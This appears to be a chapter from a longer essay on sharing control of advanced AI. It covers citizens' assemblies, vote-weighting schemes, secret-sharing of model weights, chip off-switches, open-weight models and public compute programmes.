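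### Choosing people by lot

Governments cast states' equal votes, and some of those governments are unelected. A citizens' assembly gives ordinary people a say instead. Organisers invite people at random, then draw members from those who accept so that the group resembles the population in age, sex, region and education. Nobody can buy a seat or campaign for one. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question in small groups, and vote on recommendations.

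The group can be small. If 55 per cent of a population supports a rule, a random group of 100 people will contain a majority for it about 82 per cent of the time, and a group of 1,000 will do so about 99.9 per cent of the time. Real assemblies are less representative because most people decline the invitation, and those who accept may care more about the subject.

An assembly that only advises can still have a large effect. In 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion. This helped lead Parliament, which had promised to respond to the assembly's recommendations, to put the question to a referendum. The referendum passed in 2018 with 66 per cent of the vote.

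AI developers have tried parts of this method. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the experiment in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). The organisers chose a sample that broadly resembled the adult population. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, but hardly deliberated because Polis doesn't let users reply to each other.

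Polis sorts people into groups that vote alike. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement as

(*a* + 1)/(*v* + 2),

where *a* is the number of members who agreed and *v* is the number who voted. It then multiplies the groups' results. Suppose everyone in a group with 90 per cent of the participants agrees with a statement, but only 30 per cent of the other group does. Overall support is 93 per cent, yet the score is only about 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. A statement with 70 per cent support in both groups scores about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and ranks higher. The method therefore protects small groups from being outvoted, as long as they vote differently enough for the software to notice them.

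Anthropic edited the most widely supported statements into a list of principles and trained a research model on it. About half of the ideas in this public list matched those in Anthropic's own list, but the public list emphasized impartiality and making AI accessible more. The model trained on the public list was about as good at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's list, and showed less bias in tests covering nine social categories.

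The participants decided much of what went into the research model, although Anthropic's staff chose the cutoff and the final wording. They had much less influence on Anthropic's product, Claude. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written mainly by its staff.

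OpenAI ran a comparable exercise in 2025 for *Collective alignment*, published that August. More than 1,000 people in several countries ranked possible answers to contentious questions and explained their choices. OpenAI compared the rankings with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and found that they mostly agreed. Where they differed, it changed some rules and rejected or postponed other changes. The participants influenced the rules for a real product, but their role was advisory because OpenAI decided which objections to accept.

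A forum run by Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab in November 2025 was closer to a real assembly. About 500 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents in small online groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Companies including Meta and Oracle took part, but the results did not bind them. The UN's consultations in 2026 included far more organisations but did not sample them, so they favoured those with the time and staff to write a submission.

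### How much is an equal vote worth?

Equal votes for states and equal votes for people give very different results. The table assumes that everyone in a country votes the same way.

| | AI compute by location (%) | One vote per state (%) | One vote per person (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 72 | 0.5 | 4 |
| China | 10 | 0.5 | 17 |
| All other states | 18 | 99 | 79 |
| Herfindahl-Hirschman index | about 5,300 | about 52 | about 700 |

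Either rule would make votes far less concentrated than compute, but one vote per state is hard to call democratic. The 97 smallest UN members form a majority but together have less than 4 per cent of the world's people. Forethought objects that around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The number is closer to 60, because a country would need fewer than about 3.4 million people to have that much. The objection is still strong, since someone in Saint Kitts and Nevis would have almost 7,000 times the voting power of an American.

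Small states' votes are also cheap to buy. In *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?* (2006), Kuziemko and Werker found that American aid to a developing country rose by 59 per cent when the country held one of the council's rotating seats. A government with plenty of chips could offer some to countries that voted with it. Compute would then partly determine influence even under equal voting, but the small countries would at least get something in return.

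One vote per person avoids this distortion but favours populous states. India and China have about 35 per cent of the world's people, and with the next five largest countries they have just over half. A world assembly of 1,000 people drawn by lot would have about 177 Indians, 172 Chinese and 42 Americans. A majority drawn from seven countries is less alarming than a majority held by seven governments, because people from one country often disagree. But Chinese members may not be able to disagree safely with their government in public. A secret ballot would protect them when they vote, but not when they speak in discussions.

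### Would global democracy favour authoritarian rule?

Forethought also argues that global democratic control of an AGI project might increase the risk of authoritarianism. It cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern their country. In the countries most likely to join its proposed project, the figure was 31 per cent.

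The wording and the number of countries match a 2023 Pew Research Center survey. Pew's own summary gives a much lower figure, a median of 31 per cent across the 24 countries. The most likely explanation is that Forethought weighted the countries by population. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, and 85 per cent of Indians approved of at least one of the two systems. India would contribute about 35 of the 64 percentage points, and without it the average would fall to about 49 per cent. Weighting by population is reasonable for estimating what would happen under one vote per person, but it makes the result depend heavily on India. The survey also left out China.

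Even if the figures are right, they are weak evidence about how people would vote on AI. Pew found that a median of 77 per cent considered representative democracy a good system, so many people must approve of both. Someone who wants a strong leader at home may also be especially unwilling to accept a strong foreign one. The figure of 31 per cent is also not reassuring for the project's likely members. In the United States, which would have 52 per cent of the project's votes, it was 32 per cent.

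Forethought's worry is more persuasive when each state has one vote. Authoritarian governments would cast many of those votes, whatever their citizens thought, and might oppose rules that stopped them from using AI for surveillance or repression.

It also argues that including everyone adds little moral diversity. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people multiplies the number by 100 million, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion multiplies it by only about ten. But this measure treats every tenfold increase as equally valuable, so rule by 1,000 billionaires would be three-eighths of the way from a dictatorship to a democracy of 100 million. It also doesn't account for who is excluded. If everyone in a coalition lives in a rich country, adding more of that country's citizens does little for someone in Nigeria whose interests differ from theirs.

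### If the owners of compute ignore the result

The most practical objection is that the United States, or a company with a million chips, can disregard a vote it dislikes. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* similarly notes that the Dialogue lacks the legal authority to turn its discussions into action. The experiments at Anthropic and OpenAI had more effect, but only because the companies wanted the advice.

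The usual reply is that people are more willing to obey rules they helped make. This may help with governments that have to enforce a rule at home, but there is little sign that it would restrain a developer in a race. Legitimacy could restrain developers indirectly. If a large majority of countries backed the same safety test, they could all require it of models sold in their markets, and a developer that refused would lose customers. That would take national laws as well as a UN vote.

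Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Network architecture for global AI policy*, propose many overlapping groups instead of one central body. They point out that no broad agreement on military AI is possible unless the United States and China agree first. They also want to give poorer countries better access to the bodies that write technical standards. Developers already use such standards, so helping to write them could affect AI systems sooner than a vote at the UN.

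Local knowledge is a better argument for consultation than for votes. People in a country may be the first to notice that a model gives dangerous medical advice in their language or that criminals are using it in a new kind of fraud. Developers need to hear about these problems, but neither local knowledge nor the developers' own expertise justifies control over every other decision.

### Requiring two majorities

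A body can also count votes in two ways and require a majority in both. Most amendments to the IMF's founding treaty need the support of three-fifths of the members and 85 per cent of the weighted votes. In the EU's Council, most laws need the support of 55 per cent of the member states, representing 65 per cent of the population. The Seabed Authority's chambers serve a similar purpose.

Suppose developers A, B, C and D have 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the compute, and passing a rule requires both 70 per cent of the compute-weighted votes and the agreement of three of the four developers. A and B could pass a rule by themselves if only the weighted vote counted, but with both requirements they also need C or D.

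| Rule | A's power (%) | B's power (%) | C's power (%) | D's power (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70% of weighted votes | 50 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| 70% of weighted votes and three of the four | 40 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

These are the developers' shares of Banzhaf power. A keeps its veto, so it has a reason to join, while C and D have twice as much power as before. The second majority can also weaken the incentive to race. If D doubled its compute, its power would rise from 10 to 20 per cent under the weighted rule but stay at 20 per cent under the double rule.

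This works only if A can't add members. In a body of companies, A could split off a subsidiary with its own vote, so the body would need an affiliate rule like California's. States can't easily do the same, though they can pressure their allies.

Two majorities are harder to reach than one, so deadlock is more likely, and its effect depends on what developers may do without a decision. If they may train whatever they like until the body passes a rule, A only has to refuse to vote for one. If they need approval before training a model above a certain size, A has to persuade two of the other members each time. Requiring approval gives the smaller members real power over the leader, so A would be much less willing to accept it.

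## Dividing control: shared keys, open models and public compute

A body that decides by vote still has to get the outvoted members to comply, and those members may own the data centres. Another approach is to divide control of the technology. Governments can split the key to a model so that no country can use it alone. Developers can publish their models so that nobody needs permission to run them, and public bodies can buy computing power for people who have none.

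### Splitting a secret

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock their papers in a cabinet that any six of them can open but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's method replaces each scientist's keys with a single number.

Suppose the secret is the number 5, and any two of three people should be able to restore it. The organiser draws a line that starts at a height of 5 and rises by the same random amount with each step, say 3. Each person receives one height, which is 8 after one step, 11 after two or 14 after three. Any two of them can redraw the line and follow it back to 5. Someone who knows only that the height after one step is 8 can't work out the secret, because the line could have started anywhere.

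For a secret *s* that needs *k* people, the organiser uses a curve:

*q*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*ₖ₋₁*x*^(*k*−1),

where the *a*'s are random numbers. Each person gets one point on the curve. Any *k* points fit only one such curve, and its height at *x* = 0 is the secret. With *k* − 1 points, there is exactly one curve for every possible secret. The method works with remainders after division by a large prime number, which makes all those secrets equally likely. A holder with too few pieces therefore can't find the secret, however much compute it has.

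If a secret is split into *n* pieces so that any *k* holders can use it, any *n* − *k* + 1 holders can prevent its use by refusing. The holders can also replace all the pieces without changing the secret, so a thief can't combine old pieces with new ones.

The internet's address system already uses this method. According to the textbook chapter *Secret Sharing*, any five of seven key-holders can together restore the system's main security key. But those seven people all want the internet to work, while the members of an AGI project might gain a great deal by breaking the rule.

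### Nine founders, one model

Forethought's plan for an international AGI project would encrypt the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and divide them among the nine founders. Any six founders together could unlock the model, so any four could block it. The United States could win every ordinary vote but couldn't unlock the model alone. Each founder would have equal power over the key (one-ninth on the Banzhaf index), so New Zealand would have as much as the United States.

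However, six of the other founders could unlock the model without the United States. They could also run it, because half of the project's compute would be outside American territory. The US government would be unlikely to pay for most of a project on those terms.

Giving some holders more pieces than others could solve this problem. Shamir gives the example of a company whose president holds three pieces while an ordinary executive holds one. If unlocking the model took nine pieces, the United States could hold four and the eight other founders one each. The other eight couldn't unlock the model by themselves. The United States would need five of them, and any four could stop it. This would match the project's proposed rule for major decisions. But if the founders divided 100 pieces in proportion to the compute each country hosts, the United States would get about 72, enough to meet a two-thirds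 requirement alone, and splitting the key would not protect its partners.

A more serious weakness is that the key protects the weights only while they are locked, and chips need the unlocked weights to run the model. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing machine that restores the key for each signature and then destroys it, but a project that used its model all day would have the weights unlocked all day. Whoever controlled the data centre might copy them and could then ignore the other founders. The company that trained the model would also have the weights before anyone divided the key. A split key therefore works best for a model the founders have decided not to use for now.

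Special hardware could reduce this risk. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that supervises it. The device would encrypt the weights before they left it, possibly so that only certain other devices could read them. But frontier training uses hundreds or thousands of chips at once, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that the protected mode on current AI chips does not yet work across several of them.

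### Switching off the chips

The kill switches in Forethought's plan would leave a country that stole the model with fewer chips to run it on.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that need regular permission to keep working, like those in Aguirre's plan for a compute limit, because a signal to stop might never reach a chip in a shielded building. Thousands of small circuits inside each chip would control essential functions, such as routing data. Each circuit produces a random number, and an outside authority signs a licence that works only for that number. The licence adds to the circuit's allowance, which falls with every operation, and the circuit stops when the allowance reaches zero. A thief would have to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie calculates that 10,000 circuits would take up only about 0.5 per cent of a chip like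 the H100. Several governments could share the signing key.

The founders would have to decide how many of them are needed to stop the chips. Suppose each has a 2 per cent chance a year of wrongly trying to stop them, because of an error, a hack or a quarrel. If any founder can act alone, the chance of a wrongful shutdown is 1 − 0.98⁹, or about 17 per cent a year. If four are needed and their mistakes are independent, the chance is about 1 in 50,000 a year. A quarrel between Washington and its allies could affect several founders at once, so the real risk would be higher, but still much lower than if any founder could act alone.

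A footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* says that the United States might not accept kill switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those. This would stop the United States from seizing its partners' chips, but if the other eight founders owned half and destroyed them, the United States could keep using the rest.

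*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) also describes a scheme in which rival blocs could use such switches to disable much of each other's AI compute. Countries that were falling behind could negotiate a slowdown or a share of the technology by threatening to use their switch, which would be less dangerous than threatening to bomb data centres. The chips might accept new rules only if all or most members had signed them. A country that wanted to leave would have to make unrestricted chips, which would take time and warn the others. But each bloc would have a reason to hide a stock of unrestricted chips in case the other side used its switch.

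These schemes would reduce one country's control over the use of a model or a group of chips. The same countries would still own the chips, and those outside the agreement would gain no control. The schemes may also come too late. Ansari rates off-switches as needing more research, and joint cryptographic approval of training runs as speculative, with no prototype. Ansari also cites an estimate that chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely, or about five and a half to eight years in total.

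*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that the main obstacle to governed chips is adoption rather than technology. Adoption looks harder for off-switches than for passive monitoring, since few customers would choose a chip that foreign governments could turn off. But the lack of prototypes matters too, because governments can't require a product that nobody has shown to work.

### Open weights

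A developer gives up much more control when it publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough hardware can then run and modify the model, and the developer can't take it back.

Open models are only months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, 93 days behind on 3 December and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind. On Epoch AI's general index of model ability, the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. The lag is longer for hacking and other cyber skills, at six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

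The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests as on public ones. If the same were true of Epoch's index, the lag would be nearer eight months than four. But private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, which may reduce the models' performance and exaggerate the gap.

The most obvious gain for users of open models is that nobody can cut them off. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes this argument in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (July 2026). He describes a policy under which Anthropic could secretly give worse answers to users who seemed to be training rival systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism. Konwinski objects less to the policy than to the company's assumption that the decision was its to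 make. A user who had the model's weights could have kept using the old version.

How much more power users gain depends on their hardware. New laptop chips can run a model with 120 billion parameters, according to *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (Stanger, 2026). At half a byte per parameter, that model takes up about 60 gigabytes. Moonshot's 2025 model Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters and would take up about 500 gigabytes, so most people would have to rent a server. The hosting company could cut them off, but they could move the same model to another host.

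Open weights may even make compute more important. If A has 40 units of compute and D has 10, and both use the same published model to do AI research, A can run four times as many copies, so D gets only a quarter as much research done even though its model is no longer worse. Someone also has to pay to train the next model. If Moonshot stopped publishing its weights, users could keep Kimi K3.1 Pro but would have to find the compute to train a successor.

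Open weights could make companies less eager to race. Suppose a new model costs 50 to train and earns 10 a month until an open model matches it. If that takes eight months, the company earns 80 and makes a profit, but if it takes four, the company earns only 40 and loses money. This assumes that customers switch at once and that the developer wants only profit. A government that wanted a military advantage might race even harder if its lead would soon disappear, and a company could keep its best model secret and use it internally.

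Publishing weights also makes it easier for others to join a race or undermine a slowdown. If five developers agree to pause, others can keep improving existing open models.

### Many holders or few

The strongest argument for fewer holders is that one careless or malicious user may be enough to cause a disaster. If each of *n* holders has an independent chance *p* of causing one in a year, the chance of at least one is

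1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 1 per cent, this is about 5 per cent for five holders and 63 per cent for 100. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a related problem. If any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member is likely to act even when the others rightly think the action is too dangerous. Publishing a dangerous model is an example, because one developer can decide for everyone and nobody can reverse the decision.

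The same formula can favour openness if the task is to find a fault. If each independent research group has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a dangerous fault, five groups have a 23 per cent chance of finding it between them, and 50 groups have a 92 per cent chance. This is close to Konwinski's view that safety depends on correcting errors, which happens faster when more people can look for them. But finding the fault helps much less if people keep running the old version. A closed developer can replace a faulty model for all its customers at once, whereas the publisher of an open model can only ask users to update.

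More holders also make it harder for one person to seize control, but only if the holders are similarly strong. If six of nine founders must agree to unlock a model, a founder who wants to seize control needs five accomplices. Open weights require no such agreement, so a holder with most of the world's compute can act alone. They therefore protect people better against losing access than against domination.

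The best number of holders probably depends on what the model can do. Stanger would keep less dangerous abilities open to everyone and require users of the most dangerous ones to prove their identity and location. For a model that could help make a biological weapon, even a small chance of misuse by each user adds up quickly, so a few holders who check each other seem safer. For a model that mainly helps people write and program, the bigger danger is that a few companies decide who may use it.

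Someone still has to decide which abilities are too dangerous to share. Stanger notes that Anthropic offered its most capable model to only about 50 vetted partners in April. She accepts that this may have been responsible, but objects that a single company made the decision. A public body could make that decision instead, but officials would then have a similar power to exclude others.

### Public compute

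People who can't afford to run or improve an open model could use publicly funded compute. Since January 2024, the US National Science Foundation has run a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers time on government and company machines. The EU's "AI factories" offer supercomputers and technical help to researchers and start-ups. The largest European machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, each roughly as fast as an H100. California's SB 53 created a group to plan a public cloud called CalCompute. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027, but the project depends on money from the legislature.

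The table compares the American and European programmes with private compute. The last column assumes that all the chips could work together at 40 per cent of their top speed.

| Holder | Approximate compute (H100 equivalents) | Time for a training run of 10^26 FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NAIRR pilot at its launch | 5,000 | 19 months |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 4 months |
| Colossus 1, one private site | over 200,000 | about 2 weeks |
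| OpenAI's total use, end of 2025 | 1,743,000 | under 2 days |

JUPITER could train a model large enough to meet the compute threshold in the American state laws, but only by turning away every other user for four months. Public supercomputers like this are more useful for testing models, adapting open ones and training small ones. The EU also plans several "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each, but each would still be much smaller than OpenAI's fleet was at the end of 2025.

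Public compute mainly reduces concentration in research. With it, a university can study a model without its developer's help and publish results the developer dislikes. The university is less independent when companies donate some of the compute, as they do for NAIRR. Stanger argues that universities can't govern AI companies independently while relying on them for computing power.

She would instead give the job to libraries and other local institutions, which would run small AI systems with capped compute. Each system would shut down after a few years unless the community renewed it. A first network of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full national network would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five. Each year, the full network would cost about 2 per cent of what the largest data-centre companies are expected to spend on infrastructure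 in 2026. It could give people a real alternative for everyday use, but it wouldn't stop a private developer from building a far stronger model.

Konwinski wants a more ambitious "research commons" with frontier-scale compute, although he concedes that it wouldn't match the budgets of the largest companies. A public project that could train frontier models would weaken those companies' hold on the technology, but it would also add another competitor at the frontier and might end up racing them. Its funders could require safety tests before each large training run, or avoid the race by limiting the project to studying models that others had built.

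### A global alliance and a personal allowance

National programmes mostly serve countries that can already afford some compute. *Building a Global Alliance for Compute Power*, a draft from the Brazilian research institute ITS Rio, proposes an international buyer modelled on GAVI, the alliance that has bought vaccines for poorer countries since 2000. Governments, companies and charities would pool their money, buy compute in bulk and provide it through regional centres. Countries would pay a larger share as they grew richer.

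The funding so far is tiny compared with the need. Brazil has only about 0.2 per cent of the world's computing power, according to Digital Watch's *WS #462 Bridging the Compute Divide a Global Alliance for AI* (2025), a record of a panel on the idea. Canada and Britain announced a $10 million compute network, enough to buy 250 H100 equivalents at the earlier price of $40,000 each.

Bulk buying worked for vaccines partly because large, reliable orders encouraged manufacturers to produce more. It may work less well for AI chips, because chipmakers already have rich customers for almost everything they produce. At the panel, OpenAI's Ivy Lau-Schindewolf said that everyone needed more compute, so unequal access was only part of the problem. An alliance would therefore have to outbid those customers or persuade a government to reserve chips for it. The chips would also need replacing every few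 years, so poorer countries could remain dependent on donors and on the exporting country's permission.

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes a cheaper first step in *Enhancing Global AI Governance through Compute Resource Management*. Owners of large clusters would report each cluster's location, size and users to an international registry. The registry wouldn't give Brazil any chips, but it would help governments see whether an alliance or a national programme was reducing concentration.

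In May 2024, Sam Altman suggested giving compute to individuals instead. Under "universal basic compute", everyone would get a share of a future model's computing power and could use it, sell it or give it away. Suppose governments set aside a tenth of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents that vendors had sold by the end of 2025 and divided the time equally among 8.2 billion people. Each person would get about 21 seconds a day on one H100, worth a little over $4 a year at a rental price of $2 an hour.

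The allowance would be worth more if the supply of compute kept growing quickly. But many poor people would have good reason to sell theirs, and the largest developers would be the most likely buyers. The sales would spread money to more people but return the compute to the companies that already had the most. Even people who kept their share would depend on the owner of the data centre, who could change the model or the terms of use.

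People would have more control if a public body owned the chips and let them pool their computing time. A city of a million people would then have the equivalent of about 240 H100s running continuously. That could run open models for many local services, but it is only about a hundredth of JUPITER's capacity.
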